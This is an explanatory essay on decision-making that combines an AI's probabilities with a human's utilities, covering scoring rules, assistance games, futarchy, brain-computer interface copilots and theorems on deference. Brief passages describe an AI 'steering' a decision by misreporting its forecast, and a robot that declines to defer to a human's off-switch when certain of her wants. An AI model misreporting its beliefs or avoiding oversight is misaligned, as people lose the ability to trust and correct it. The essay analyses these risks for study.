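# Joint decision-makers in which an AI supplies the beliefs and a human supplies the values

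## How a decision is built from probabilities and utilities

Decision theory studies how to choose when the outcome is uncertain. Its standard rule is to choose the act with the highest expected utility, which is calculated from probabilities and utilities. Probabilities express how likely the decision-maker thinks various outcomes are, and utilities express how much she wants them. Both usually come from the same person, but a composite decision-maker applies the same rule using one party's probabilities and another party's utilities. When an AI provides the probabilities and a human provides the utilities, the AI is the belief supplier and the human is the value supplier.

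### States, acts and outcomes

The statistician Leonard Savage set out the vocabulary in 1954. A state is a way the world may be, which the decision-maker is uncertain about and does not control. An act is an option open to her. An outcome is what results from an act in a state. Thoma's *Decision Theory* uses the example of deciding whether to spend a year living on a boat. The boat is either seaworthy or not (two states), and she can go or stay at home (two acts). Life on a sound boat has a utility of 200, life on a storm-damaged one 20, and life at home 100 in either state. If she thinks there is an even chance that the boat is seaworthy, going has an expected utility of 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 20 = 110. This is higher than the 100 for staying at home, so she should go.

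That weighted average is the expected utility of an act. In general, with P(s) for the probability of state s, U for utility, and o(a, s) for the outcome of act a in state s:

$$EU(a) = \sum_s P(s) \, U(o(a,s))$$

The utilities have to be more than a ranking. Knowing only that she likes the sound boat best and the damaged one least leaves open whether the average is above or below 100. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes a way to measure utilities that goes back to Frank Ramsey in 1926. Suppose someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. She chooses between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, with the chance of Cardiff adjusted until she is indifferent. If that chance is 3/4, Bangkok has a utility of 3/4 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1. The scale is arbitrary. Utilities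 of 1 for Amsterdam, 4 for Bangkok and 5 for Cardiff would work equally well, because multiplying every utility by the same positive number and adding the same constant never changes which act ranks highest.

The experimenter states the chances in this lottery, so the traveller only has to decide how much she wants each holiday. This makes it at least conceivable that a person could supply her utilities without bringing in her beliefs.

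The usual defence of maximising expected utility is a theorem. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that anyone whose preferences over lotteries meet four conditions chooses as if she were maximising the expectation of some utility function. One of the conditions, Independence, requires that if two lotteries offer the same prize with the same probability, that prize makes no difference to the choice between them. Many people violate this condition in the Allais paradox. They prefer a sure 2,400 dollars to a lottery over a hundred tickets in which 33 pay 2,500, 66 pay 2,400 and one pays nothing. But if those 66 tickets pay nothing in both options, many of the same people switch to the riskier one. No utility function over sums of money represents both preferences, so someone who stands by them has no such function to give to a composite. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's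 *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists risk-aversion of this sort as one of four challenges to expected utility theory, alongside infinite value, incommensurable goods and imprecise probabilities, but still calls it the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality.

### The composite rule

The composite rule changes the formula only by saying whose numbers go where. Choose the act a that maximises

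$$\sum_s P_{AI}(s) \, U_H(o(a,s))$$

where P_AI is the AI's probability function and U_H is the human's utility function.

The rule never has to compare one party's utilities with another's, because the composite uses only the human's and ignores any wishes the AI may have. A scheme that averaged the wishes of the human and the AI would need to put them on a common scale. The lottery method doesn't provide one, since two people who both assign Bangkok a utility of 3/4 may differ enormously in how much any of the outcomes matters to them.

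The composite's choices are also coherent. Savage proved that the preferences of anyone who satisfies his axioms can be represented by a probability function and a utility function together, and the composite has one of each. Its preferences will not be cyclic, and it will not accept a series of trades that guarantees a loss. But this is weak reassurance, because Savage's theorem starts from the preferences of a single agent, while the composite takes its probabilities from the AI and its utilities from the human. It may well choose an act that neither would have chosen alone.

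The textbook chapter *Decision Problems* sets out three conditions for Savage's framework. Each state must determine what each act leads to. The states must be causally and probabilistically independent of the act. An outcome must have the same value regardless of which state it occurs in or which act produced it.

The independence condition often fails in ordinary life. Someone deciding whether to give up smoking cares about how long she will live, and smoking affects that. Richard Jeffrey's theory of 1965 deals with such cases by letting the probabilities depend on the act, and the composite rule can borrow the idea:

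$$\sum_s P_{AI}(s \mid a) \, U_H(o(a,s))$$

The AI must now give a separate forecast for each act, and "the probability of s given a" can be read in two ways. Jeffrey's formula treats the act as evidence, while causal decision theorists want the probability to reflect only what the act would bring about. An AI trained on insurance records might find that people who buy flood cover suffer more floods than people who do not, because those on low ground are keener to buy. In Jeffrey's formula, that correlation would count as a reason to buy, even though buying a policy does not cause floods. For someone on low ground, the choice of reading could decide whether to buy.

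### The flood insurance example

Take a household that can buy flood insurance for the coming year. These are its utilities:

| | Flood | No flood |
|---|---|---|
| Buy | +70 | −30 |
| Do not buy | 0 | 0 |

The figures fit a premium of 30 and a payout of 100, if a unit of money is worth a unit of utility. Each column measures outcomes relative to not buying in that same state, so the zeros do not mean that an uninsured flood does no harm. If the chance of a flood does not depend on the act, this choice of baseline does not affect which act has the higher expected utility, because adding a fixed amount to every entry in the flood column raises the expected utility of both acts equally.

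Let p be the probability of a flood. Then buying has an expected utility of

70p − 30(1 − p) = 100p − 30

and not buying has an expected utility of 0. Buying is better when 100p is more than 30, that is, when p is above 0.3.

The household thinks the probability of a flood is 0.5. At that probability, buying is worth +20, so the household would buy if it decided alone. The AI estimates the probability at 0.2, which makes buying worth −10. The composite uses the AI's probability and the household's utilities, so it does not buy.

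The threshold of 0.3 depends only on the household's utilities. It is the loss from a needless policy divided by the sum of that loss and the gain from a needed one, 30/(30 + 70). The AI's forecast affects the decision only by being above or below this threshold, so forecasts of 0.05 and 0.29 lead to the same act, while 0.31 leads to a different one. Changing the utilities can change the decision just as changing the forecast can. If cover in a flood were worth +170 to the household, the threshold would drop to 30/200 = 0.15, and the composite would buy the policy on the AI's unchanged forecast of 0.2.

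Economists have studied problems of this shape, in which one act has the same payoff in every state and the other's payoff depends on the state. In *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019) treat AI as an improvement in prediction and call the work of determining the payoffs "judgment". In their model, judgment takes effort for each state. Similarly, someone had to think about what a flood would be like to arrive at +70 and −30.

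### How to judge a probability

Whether the household is right to replace its 0.5 with the AI's 0.2 depends on how good the AI's probabilities are. A single flood or dry year can't settle this, because either is compatible with both numbers, but a long record of the AI's forecasts and their outcomes can provide better evidence.

The first thing to check in such a record is calibration, meaning that events given probability p happen in a fraction p of cases. In Dawid's example from *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, a forecaster is well calibrated if 30 percent of the events to which he assigns a 30 percent probability occur in the long run.

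A forecaster can be calibrated while knowing very little. Suppose that twenty of a hundred houses flood in a typical year. One forecaster gives every house a probability of 0.2 and is perfectly calibrated. Another gives 0.6 to twenty houses on low ground, of which twelve flood, and 0.1 to the other eighty, of which eight flood. She is also perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts are much more useful. If every owner faces the insurance choice above, all hundred decline when they use the first forecaster's probabilities, but the twenty on low ground buy when they use the second's, for a total gain of 12 × 70 − 8 × 30 = 600. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call the concentration of forecasts sharpness and hold that a forecaster should aim for as much of it as calibration allows. They point out that forecasts that only repeat the historical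 average are calibrated by construction but often lack sharpness.

A proper scoring rule grades forecasts so that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. The oldest is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced in 1950. It is a penalty of (p − x)², where p is the reported probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025), Brier was the first to look for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not "play".

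Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of a flood is 0.2, and her penalty is the squared distance between the probability she reports, p, and the outcome, x, which is 1 if there is a flood and 0 if there isn't. If she reports 0.2, her expected penalty is 0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.16. If she reports 0.35, it rises to 0.1825. In general, if she believes the probability is q, her expected penalty is q(1 − q) + (p − q)², so misreporting her belief adds the square of the difference between p and q. Other penalties that look sensible can favor a dishonest report. If the penalty were the plain distance between p and x, she would expect a penalty of 0.32 for reporting 0.2 but only 0.2 for reporting that a flood is impossible.

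The better of the two calibrated forecasters also gets the lower Brier score. The one who gives 0.2 to every house averages 0.16, and the one who tells low ground from high averages 0.12. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI forecasting agents, already applies the Brier score to the agents' probabilities for events on prediction markets. The paper contrasts the score with trading profit, which an agent can raise by betting heavily on near-certainties without predicting any better.

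### Why divide the work, and on what assumptions

Utilities have no equivalent of the Brier score, because nothing that happens next year could show that the household was wrong to put +70 on being covered in a flood. As Thoma explains, expected utility theory does not prescribe what anyone's ends should be, and many read it as an account of what it is to take suitable means to whatever ends a person has. So the two inputs seem to belong to different people. The better-informed party should presumably have the last word on the probability of a flood, which is a question of fact, while whoever has to live in the house should decide the value of being insured.

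The case for treating the AI as the better-informed party grows stronger as its record improves. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) cites tasks on which AI had already overtaken human experts, including image classification and language understanding, and warns that irrational scepticism can lead people to reject the better judgment. But it proposes weighing an AI's output as one reason among others, together with the rest of a person's evidence, rather than adopting anything as blunt as the composite rule. If the household knows that a neighbour's new wall sends water towards its door and the AI lacks that information, the composite rule discards it along with the 0.5, unless somebody tells the AI.

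*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) recalls a result from the theory of deference: under standard conditions, a person adopts an expert's probabilities on learning them if and only if she would willingly delegate her decisions to that expert. But the result assumes that the two have the same values. Someone who trusts an AI's forecasts but doubts its aims can combine the forecasts with her own utilities, as the composite does, instead of letting the AI make the whole decision.

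One of the arrangement's three assumptions is that the human's utilities can be measured separately from their probabilities. One way to attempt this is to have the person choose between lotteries with stated chances. Observing ordinary choices is not enough, because the same choices can fit quite different probabilities if an outcome's value can depend on the state of the world, as Baccelli (2019) shows in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*.

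The utilities must also fit the AI's description of the world. Savage needed outcomes specific enough to include everything that matters to the person. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is lemonade, which is better on a hot day, so the utility should be assigned to "I drink lemonade in hot weather" rather than the coarser "I drink lemonade". The household's +70 is similarly assigned to "a flood", which could mean an inch of water in the cellar or the loss of the ground floor. The AI's states might be river levels at an upstream gauge, which the household has no feelings about. If someone asks the household how good it would be to go without insurance next year, its answer will already include a guess about the weather.

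Finally, the AI has to report what it believes. If it believes the probability is 0.2 but reports 0.35, the composite buys insurance. Changing the composite's act by choosing what probabilities to report is called steering. Under the Brier score, this misreport raises the AI's expected penalty by 0.0225, which an AI with any stake in the sale of insurance might consider small.

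## Proposals in which the AI predicts and the human evaluates

The household in the insurance example can see the AI's estimate of 0.2 before anyone buys or declines a policy. Some proposals for dividing the work this way don't let the human see the AI's prediction before the decision is made. Economists have modelled the division as one between workers and machines, computer scientists have used it to design robots that serve a person, and the economist Robin Hanson has proposed a form of government based on it. Engineers have also built brain-computer interfaces that come close to it. Each of these systems gets the human's values in a different way.

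### Prediction and costly judgment

Agrawal and colleagues use "judgment" to mean working out payoffs, such as the household's +70 and −30, and ask how its cost affects the value of a prediction. In one of their examples, a bank decides whether to approve a credit card transaction. The bank approves the transaction if it knows it is legitimate and refuses if it knows it is fraudulent. When the bank is unsure, it needs to know both the probability of fraud and how bad it is to turn away an honest customer compared with paying for a fraud. An AI can supply the probability, but in the model only a person can work out the payoffs.

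The model fixes two states and two acts in advance. The safe act pays S in either state. The risky act pays a high amount R or a low amount r, where R > S > r. The decision-maker does not know beforehand which amount the risky act pays in each state, and for each state she puts the chance of R at v. She learns from a prediction which state is true, and she learns through judgment, one state at a time, whether the risky act would pay R or r in that state.

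Agrawal and colleagues assume that she chooses the safe act unless she learns something, so vR + (1 − v)r is no more than S. They also assume that she chooses the safe act if she knows the risky act is good in one state and bad in the other but not which state is true.

Judgment takes time. In each period she succeeds with probability λ, and otherwise she has to try again, while every period of delay multiplies her eventual payoff by a factor δ below 1. On average, waiting for judgment multiplies the payoff by

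$$\hat\lambda = \frac{\lambda}{1-(1-\lambda)\delta}$$

If she succeeds half the time and each delay reduces her payoff by a tenth, this comes to about 0.91, compared with 1 if judgment were instant.

If R = 20, S = 12, r = 0, v = 1/2 and the two states are equally likely, a prediction alone is worthless to the human. She learns which state is true but not what the risky act pays there, so she still expects 10 from it and takes the safe 12. If she can also judge, she only has to think about the state the AI has identified. Half the time she finds that the risky act pays 20, and otherwise she takes 12, so prediction and judgment together are worth 16λ̂. This is better than taking 12 at once if λ̂ is above 0.75.

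Without a prediction, she can take 12 immediately. She can also judge one state and take the risky act if it is good there, which is worth 13.5λ̂. Or, having found that the risky act is good in one state, she can go on to judge the other before committing herself, which is worth 6λ̂ + 8λ̂². The value of a prediction is the difference between what she gets with it and the best she can do without it:

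| λ̂ | Best without a prediction | With a prediction | Value of the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 12.00 | 12.00 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 12.00 | 12.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.90 | 12.15 | 14.40 | 2.25 |
| 0.94 | 12.71 | 15.04 | 2.33 |
| 1.00 | 14.00 | 16.00 | 2.00 |

Two things are complements if having more of one makes the other more valuable, and substitutes if it makes the other less valuable. Agrawal and colleagues prove that prediction and judgment are complements up to the point where the decision-maker would be willing to judge both states without a prediction (a λ̂ of about 0.94 here), and substitutes above it. Someone who judges both states waits for judgment twice, so faster judgment helps her more than it helps someone who has a prediction and needs to judge only one. The paper's abstract describes the two as complements "as long as judgment is not too difficult", which leaves out this upper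 limit. At the lower end, a person who cannot work out what she wants in reasonable time gains nothing from the AI's probabilities, however good they are, because she will choose the safe option anyway.

Agrawal and colleagues also speculate that, when there are many states, people could program a machine to act in the most common ones, because they already know what to do there. The machine could also act in the rarest states, where nobody can do better than a default. Human judgment would then be needed for the states in between, provided that the AI can identify them.

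### Leaving decisions to the machine

*Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb 2018) presents a second model, in which a person already has a rough idea of the payoffs. Judgment here means noticing something that idea leaves out. The risky act yields R in a good state and r in a bad one, and the two states are equally likely. Occasionally, a hidden opportunity adds Δ to R, or a hidden cost subtracts Δ from it.

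Without a prediction, the human chooses the safe act, so only discovering a hidden opportunity could change her mind. When the AI predicts the good state, she chooses the risky act, and only discovering a hidden cost could change her mind. Better prediction is therefore a substitute for spotting opportunities and a complement to spotting costs.

Suppose one person is responsible for many kinds of decision, which differ in the size of the hidden cost, Δ, and the more kinds she watches, the worse she becomes at spotting hidden costs. With R = 20 and S = 12 again, a hidden cost of 10 reduces the risky payoff to 10, so noticing it saves her 2. A hidden cost of 18 reduces the payoff to 2, so noticing it saves her 10. She therefore does best to concentrate on decisions with a large Δ. Agrawal and colleagues show that when Δ is below a cut-off, she stops looking and the machine's prediction determines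 the choice, even though her attention could have improved some of those decisions. She keeps the formal authority, but the machine has what they call real authority, a distinction they take from Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole's work on organisations. If decisions with a large Δ become more common, the cut-off rises and she leaves more kinds of decision to the machine.

Below the cut-off, the decision still uses her utilities, but only the rough ones she started with. The result also depends on the machine having no interest in the outcome. Aghion and Tirole had studied subordinates who might have such an interest, but Agrawal and colleagues set that problem aside.

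### Assistance games

In 2018 Agrawal and his co-authors saw no way for an AI to work out a person's utility function, beyond rudimentary experiments in closed environments. But they pointed out that every time a person overrules a machine, the machine gains an example of her judgment to learn from. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) had already introduced a design based on this idea, called an assistance game. In this game, the robot infers the human's utilities from what she does, without her ever writing them down.

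The human and the robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter θ that stands for what the human wants. She knows θ and the robot does not. At each step both observe the state of the world and both act. The robot starts with a probability distribution over θ and revises it as it observes her. It does not take over her desires: if it learns that she wants coffee in the morning, it should bring her coffee, and should not start wanting coffee itself. In the simplest case, where the robot acts once, it chooses the act a that maximises

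$$\sum_\theta b(\theta) \sum_s P_{AI}(s \mid a) \, U_\theta(o(a,s))$$

where b(θ) is its probability that the human wants θ. This is the composite rule with the human's utility function replaced by an average over the functions she might have. The averaging brings back the problem of scale, because multiplying one candidate's utilities by ten would give it ten times the influence. Whoever writes down the possible reward functions settles this.

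Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the game with office supplies. The human makes two items, which can be paperclips, staples or one of each. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ. Suppose that θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples, and that the robot initially considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. Working alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. But if she does that here, a robot that assumes she acts as she would alone will conclude only that θ is below 0.5, and will make 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she instead makes one of each, worth 1.00, the robot concludes that she is indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on her own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that acting as one would alone is not always best when a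 robot is learning from one's actions.

In their version, the human and the robot agree about how the world works and differ only in what they know about θ. The game becomes a case of the composite rule when the robot knows more about the world than the human does, or simply has different beliefs, and plans with its own probabilities.

The calculations are hard because the assistant has to keep track of many possible goals and predict how the human will respond to it. *AssistanceZero* (2025) studies this problem in an environment where an assistant helps a user build a house. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm built houses easily when it knew the plan but struggled when it did not. AssistanceZero instead trains a neural network to predict the rewards and the user's actions, and uses those predictions to search through possible sequences of moves.

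*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) studies a version in which the robot can act at once, do nothing, or defer to the human, who then lets it go ahead or switches it off. If she is fully rational, the robot always stays under her supervision. If she sometimes makes mistakes, it does so only when it models its uncertainty about her utilities, because a robot that is certain what she wants has little reason to defer to someone who might decide wrongly.

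Their robot also departs from the composite rule in how it learns. It assigns a value to each whole act based on her choices, without separating her beliefs from her tastes. If the household regularly buys flood insurance, such a robot learns that buying ranks above not buying, and that ranking already reflects the household's 0.5. Following the ranking is closer to policy alignment, in which the AI does what the human would prefer given her own probabilities and utilities.

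### Futarchy

In Hanson's *Futarchy*, a betting market supplies the beliefs. Elected representatives define a measure of national welfare, which could start from GDP and add such things as health, leisure, inequality and the environment. Speculators then bet on which policies would raise it. When market prices clearly indicate that a proposed policy would increase expected welfare, the policy becomes law. Anyone willing to pay a deposit could propose a policy (Hanson, BBC Focus, 2009).

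Hanson suggests comparing welfare with and without a policy through conditional bets. For example, people could trade an asset that pays the value of the welfare index in ten years. Trades in one market are cancelled if the policy fails, and trades in a second market are cancelled if it passes. If the price is 104 in the first market and 101 in the second, speculators expect welfare to be higher with the policy, so it passes.

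Hanson does not want to put experts in charge, or even give them an official advisory role, because they might serve their own interests. A market rewards anyone who corrects a wrong price and takes money from people who bet without knowing much. He points out that orange juice futures have improved on government weather forecasts and betting markets have beaten Hewlett Packard's own forecasts of its printer sales. These results are encouraging, but traders learn the weather and printer sales fairly soon, while a bet on national welfare might take years to settle.

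The price of 104 is an expected welfare, so it already combines the probabilities with the representatives' values. It also reflects how well the country is likely to do if the policy passes, which may differ from the policy's effect. If speculators expect a costly programme to pass mainly when the economy is strong, the price conditional on its passing may be high even if the programme does nothing. The flood cover example had the same problem, because buying cover was evidence of living on low ground.

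The economist Tyler Cowen has said he would bet against futarchy's future because he doubts that values and beliefs separate so easily. Hanson's choice of GDP as a starting point supports this doubt. He suggests it partly because people in countries with a high GDP tend to be better off, which is a belief about what accompanies welfare. Representatives who vote on GDP's weight in the index would also be voting on that belief.

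### Brain-computer interfaces with a copilot

A brain-computer interface turns signals from a person's brain into commands for a cursor or a machine. In September 2025, Lee and colleagues published a study in *Nature Machine Intelligence* of an interface in which an AI copilot helps carry out the movement. According to UCLA's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025), four people took part, three without motor impairments and one paralysed from the waist down. They wore a cap that recorded the brain's electrical activity from outside the skull. They moved a cursor to eight targets, holding it on each for at least half a second, and used a robotic arm to move four blocks to set positions on a table.

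All four participants were significantly faster at both tasks with the copilot. The review *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces* reports that the participants without impairments reached targets at 2.1 times their unaided rate on average, and the paralysed participant at 3.9 times. He could not complete the arm task without the copilot, but with it he had a success rate of 93 percent and, UCLA reports, took about six and a half minutes.

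The experimenters set the tasks, and the participant chose where to move in carrying them out. A decoder used the participant's brain signals to work out how they were trying to move the cursor or the arm. The copilot then used the decoded movement and a camera's view of the scene to infer which target or block they were trying to reach. As in an assistance game, the AI's beliefs include beliefs about what the human wants.

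Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis* (2025) includes an assessment by the bioengineer Eduardo Fernández, who was not involved in the study. He regards identifying the goal as the main challenge, since the movements that follow are often stereotyped once the goal is known. He thinks the copilot helps without taking control away from the user, but notes that the study had a single patient and no control group, and that its tasks did not imitate daily life. A kitchen has more goals to confuse than a table with a few blocks, so a high success rate at moving blocks is little guide to how often the arm would reach for the wrong thing in a kitchen. In University of Illinois' *AI-Powered Co-pilot Offers New Autonomy for People with Paralysis* (2025), a co-author of the study expects models that generalise better to extend the copilot's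 ability to infer intent.

In *A Conversational Brain-Artificial Intelligence Interface*, Meunier, Žák and colleagues (2024) divide the goal differently. The user supplies a high-level intention through brain signals, and an AI agent works out the details of the conversation. The interface is intended to reach people with cognitive impairments, whom conventional interfaces often exclude. A high-level intention is closer to a statement of what the user wants than a decoded movement is, but it leaves the AI more to fill in, and the user may care a good deal about how the AI words a reply.

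### Whether the human sees the probabilities first

The proposals differ in what the human can check before the act, and also in who chooses the options and who carries them out:

| Proposal | Who lists the options | Who acts | What the human can see beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and judgment | The model takes two acts as given | The human, or a machine that she has programmed | The prediction |
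| Assistance game | The designer of the game | The human and the robot | A proposed act, if the robot defers |
| Futarchy | Anyone who pays a deposit | The government | Expected welfare with and without the policy |
| Interface with a copilot | The designers and the objects in view | The human and the copilot, through a cursor or arm | The movement as it begins |

Judgment works best after the prediction, because the person can then concentrate on the states that matter. Agrawal and colleagues describe a radiology report that gives a mass in the liver a 66.6 percent chance of being benign, a 33.3 percent chance of being malignant and a 0.1 percent chance of not being real. A physician can weigh the value of a biopsy in each case and order another scan if the 33.3 percent looks wrong. The Predictor in Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI proposal would likewise supply only probabilities and leave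 action to others. Futarchy's prices are public, but someone who disagrees with the price of 104 cannot tell from it which outcomes the speculators consider likely.

An assistance game has no step in which the robot reports its probabilities. If the household's robot suggests letting the insurance lapse, the household can refuse, but it cannot tell from the suggestion alone whether the robot expects a dry year or has concluded that the household doesn't much mind floods. A copilot moves the arm as it makes its inference, so the user learns what it has inferred by watching where the arm goes. She can try to steer the arm back, but she has to use the same noisy signals that the copilot was meant to compensate for.

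A designer could add a pause in which the AI displays its probabilities and waits for approval. This would slow down a robotic arm and use up the attention of someone responsible for many decisions. On Agrawal and colleagues' account, that person would do best to skip the check whenever they had little to gain from it, even if it would sometimes reveal a mistake.

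## When a person gains by deciding on someone else's probabilities

Someone who skips the check commits to the AI's probabilities before she knows what they are. She therefore has to judge the arrangement as a whole, by asking whether her current beliefs lead her to expect a better result, measured by her own utilities, from using the AI's probabilities instead of hers.

The household in the insurance example puts the chance of a flood at 0.5 and expects +20 from buying cover. Suppose it thinks the AI is equally likely to report 0.2 or 0.8, and that either report would be correct. The composite will buy after a report of 0.8, which is worth +50, and decline after a report of 0.2, which is worth 0. The household therefore expects +25, a gain of 5 over using its own estimate. If it thought the reports were unrelated to floods, it would still expect the composite to buy half the time, but each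 purchase would be worth only +20. It would then expect +10, half of what it expects from deciding alone.

### Total trust

Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, treat deferring to an expert as giving the expert power of attorney. They ask what a person must believe about an expert to prefer the expert's choice to her own in every possible decision problem. The payoffs are always hers, so this is also the question of when she would accept a composite for all her decisions. They prove that she would if and only if she totally trusts the expert:

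$$E_\pi[X \mid E_P(X) \ge t] \ge t \quad \text{for every quantity } X \text{ and every number } t$$

Here E_π is her expectation and E_P is the expert's. X can be any number that depends on the state of the world, such as the depth of water in the cellar or the payoff of an act. If she learns that the AI's expected depth is at least 30 centimetres, hers must also be at least 30, though the two need not be equal.

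The proof is short when there are only two acts, A and B. Let X be the payoff of A minus the payoff of B. Leaving ties aside, the AI picks A exactly when it expects X to be at least 0. If she totally trusts the AI, then on learning that it has picked A, she also expects X to be at least 0. The same reasoning applies to B minus A when the AI picks B. So she expects the AI's pick to be at least as good as whichever act she would have chosen alone. With three or more acts, she learns about several comparisons at once from the AI's pick, and Dorst and colleagues need a longer argument.

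For the converse, suppose that her trust fails somewhere. For example, on learning that the AI puts the chance of a flood at 0.3 or more, she would put it at only 0.25. Suppose also that an insurance policy pays 100 in a flood and has a premium just under 30. The AI will buy it whenever it reports 0.3 or more, and she expects to lose almost 5 each time, so she would rather refuse the policy whatever the AI reports. Dorst and colleagues show in the same way that any other failure of trust can lead to a bad decision, using a choice between the quantity X and a sure amount slightly below t.

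*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* illustrates the theorem with two states, a and b, which the person considers equally likely. If a is true, the AI will give it a probability of 0.8, and if b is true, the AI will give b a probability of 0.9. She doesn't know which state the AI will favour, but she is sure it will favour the true one. She can bet on either state, winning 1 if she is right and losing 1 if she is wrong, so on her own she expects 0 from either bet. If she delegates, the AI will bet on a if a is true, expecting 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and on b if b is true, expecting 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. It wins in both cases, so delegating is worth 1 to her.

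Dorst and colleagues also describe an anti-expert, which always gives a probability of 0.8 to the false state. It loses every bet, so delegating to it is worth −1. She could still defer to it under New Reflection, a popular earlier principle of deference. Under that principle, she should adopt the opinions the expert would have if it learned what its own opinions were. The anti-expert's opinions depend on which state is true, so by learning them it would learn the true state, and it therefore satisfies the principle.

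### Every decision, or only some

In the two-state example, the AI is unsure of its own probabilities because they depend on a state it is unsure about. A forecasting system, however, can usually read its own output. If an expert is certain of its own probabilities, total trust means adopting them exactly. Hardly anyone trusts a forecaster that much. The human may think, for example, that the forecaster is a little too cautious about everything.

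A person needs less trust in the AI's probabilities to do well if she uses them for only some decisions. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach* gives an example in which she thinks there is an even chance of rain, and the AI will report a probability of either 0.6 or 0.4. She considers the AI so underconfident that she would be certain of rain if it reported 0.6 and certain of a dry day if it reported 0.4. A ticket pays 1 if it rains. She would not buy it herself at a price of 0.55, but the composite, which combines the AI's probabilities with her values, would buy it after a report of 0.6. She would then expect to gain 0.45, so her expected gain before the report is 0.225. At every other price, she also does at least as well with the composite as alone.

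At a price of 0.9, though, the composite declines the ticket even after a report of 0.6, while she would buy it once she had heard the report. In general, she expects to do at least as well by hearing the report and revising her own beliefs as by committing to the AI's number, since she could still choose what the AI would have chosen. The composite makes sense when she has no time to revise her beliefs or doubts that she would do it well.

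Her trust in the AI about rain also doesn't extend to decisions that depend on its forecast as well as on the weather. Suppose a bet against rain costs 0.3, pays 1 if the day is dry, and is void unless the AI reports a 0.6 probability of rain. If it does, the AI gives a dry day a probability of 0.4 and takes the bet, which she is certain it will lose. Such bets are rare, but an umbrella seller's takings also depend on both rain and what the public was told to expect. A seller might therefore reasonably let the AI decide whether she takes an umbrella but not how many she stocks.

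### When the expert has values of its own

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach* also proves a theorem about an AI that acts on its own utilities instead of pursuing the human's payoffs. The theorem assumes that the AI is certain of its own beliefs and utilities, and that any two acts can be combined into a third that does one if a given event happens and the other if it does not. Under these assumptions, the human will let the AI make every decision only if, whenever she would prefer one act to another after learning the AI's beliefs and utilities, the AI prefers it too. If the AI considers one event more probable than another, she must also consider it at least as probable once she learns those beliefs and utilities.

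The composite discards the AI's utilities, so they cannot cause a disagreement, but the AI's probabilities still have to meet the standard. One of the paper's examples shows how much discarding the utilities helps. Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, or leave it shut and get 0. Bob learns one value that the box does not contain, but opening it is worth either 4 more to him than to Alice or 3 less, with equal probability. If it is worth 4 more, he opens it whatever he has learned, which wastes his information. If it is worth 3 less, he opens it only after ruling out −5, and so leaves some good boxes shut. A composite with his probabilities and her utilities would leave the box shut only after ruling out 8.

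| Who decides | Probabilities | Utilities | Expected payoff to Alice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Alice's | Alice's | 2.00 |
| Bob | Bob's | Bob's | 1.92 |
| Composite | Bob's | Alice's | 2.33 |

Alice should not delegate to Bob, as the paper concludes, but she gains by using what he knows.

In the paper's next example, the box contains −400, 25, 100 or 225, and Bob charges a fee of 50. He values a sum of money at its square root, with a minus sign for losses. Alice should expect to lose by delegating to him, although the paper counts this as a case for delegating and credits Bob's aversion to risk. Because he values a loss of 400 at only −20, he opens the box after ruling out 25, when its average content is −25. His choices are worth about 23 to Alice before the fee, so she would do better to leave the box shut and get 0. Even a composite would get only about 29 from Bob's information,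 so she should not pay 50 for his probabilities either.

The paper also considers reach, the set of decision problems an agent can face. Alice can reach three boxes, whose average contents are 2, 0 and −1.67. Bob can reach those three and two more, which average 2.5 and 5. They have the same beliefs and values, and each faces one of their available boxes at random and can decline it for 0. Alice expects 0.67 and Bob expects 1.90, so she would gain by letting him act for her even if he kept a fee of 1. Greater reach can also do harm. The paper mentions sophisticated manipulation and high-stakes automated negotiations as situations that an AI might enter and a person would not. An AI that adds options to a composite's list also extends its reach, and the benefit depends on whether the person's utilities cover the outcomes of those options.

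### What an honest mistake can cost

An AI that reports exactly what it believes may still be wrong. Let Q be the right probabilities and P the AI's. Let e be the total variation distance between them, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. Let R be the difference between the person's utilities for the best and worst outcomes.

Turning Q into P means moving a total probability of e from some states to others. Each unit of probability moved changes an act's expected utility by at most R, so for every act a:

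$$|EU_P(a) - EU_Q(a)| \le eR$$

Suppose the composite chooses a, while b is the best act under the right probabilities. Under P, a looks at least as good as b. Going from P to Q can lower the expected utility of a by at most eR and raise that of b by at most eR. The composite therefore loses at most

$$EU_Q(b) - EU_Q(a) \le 2eR$$

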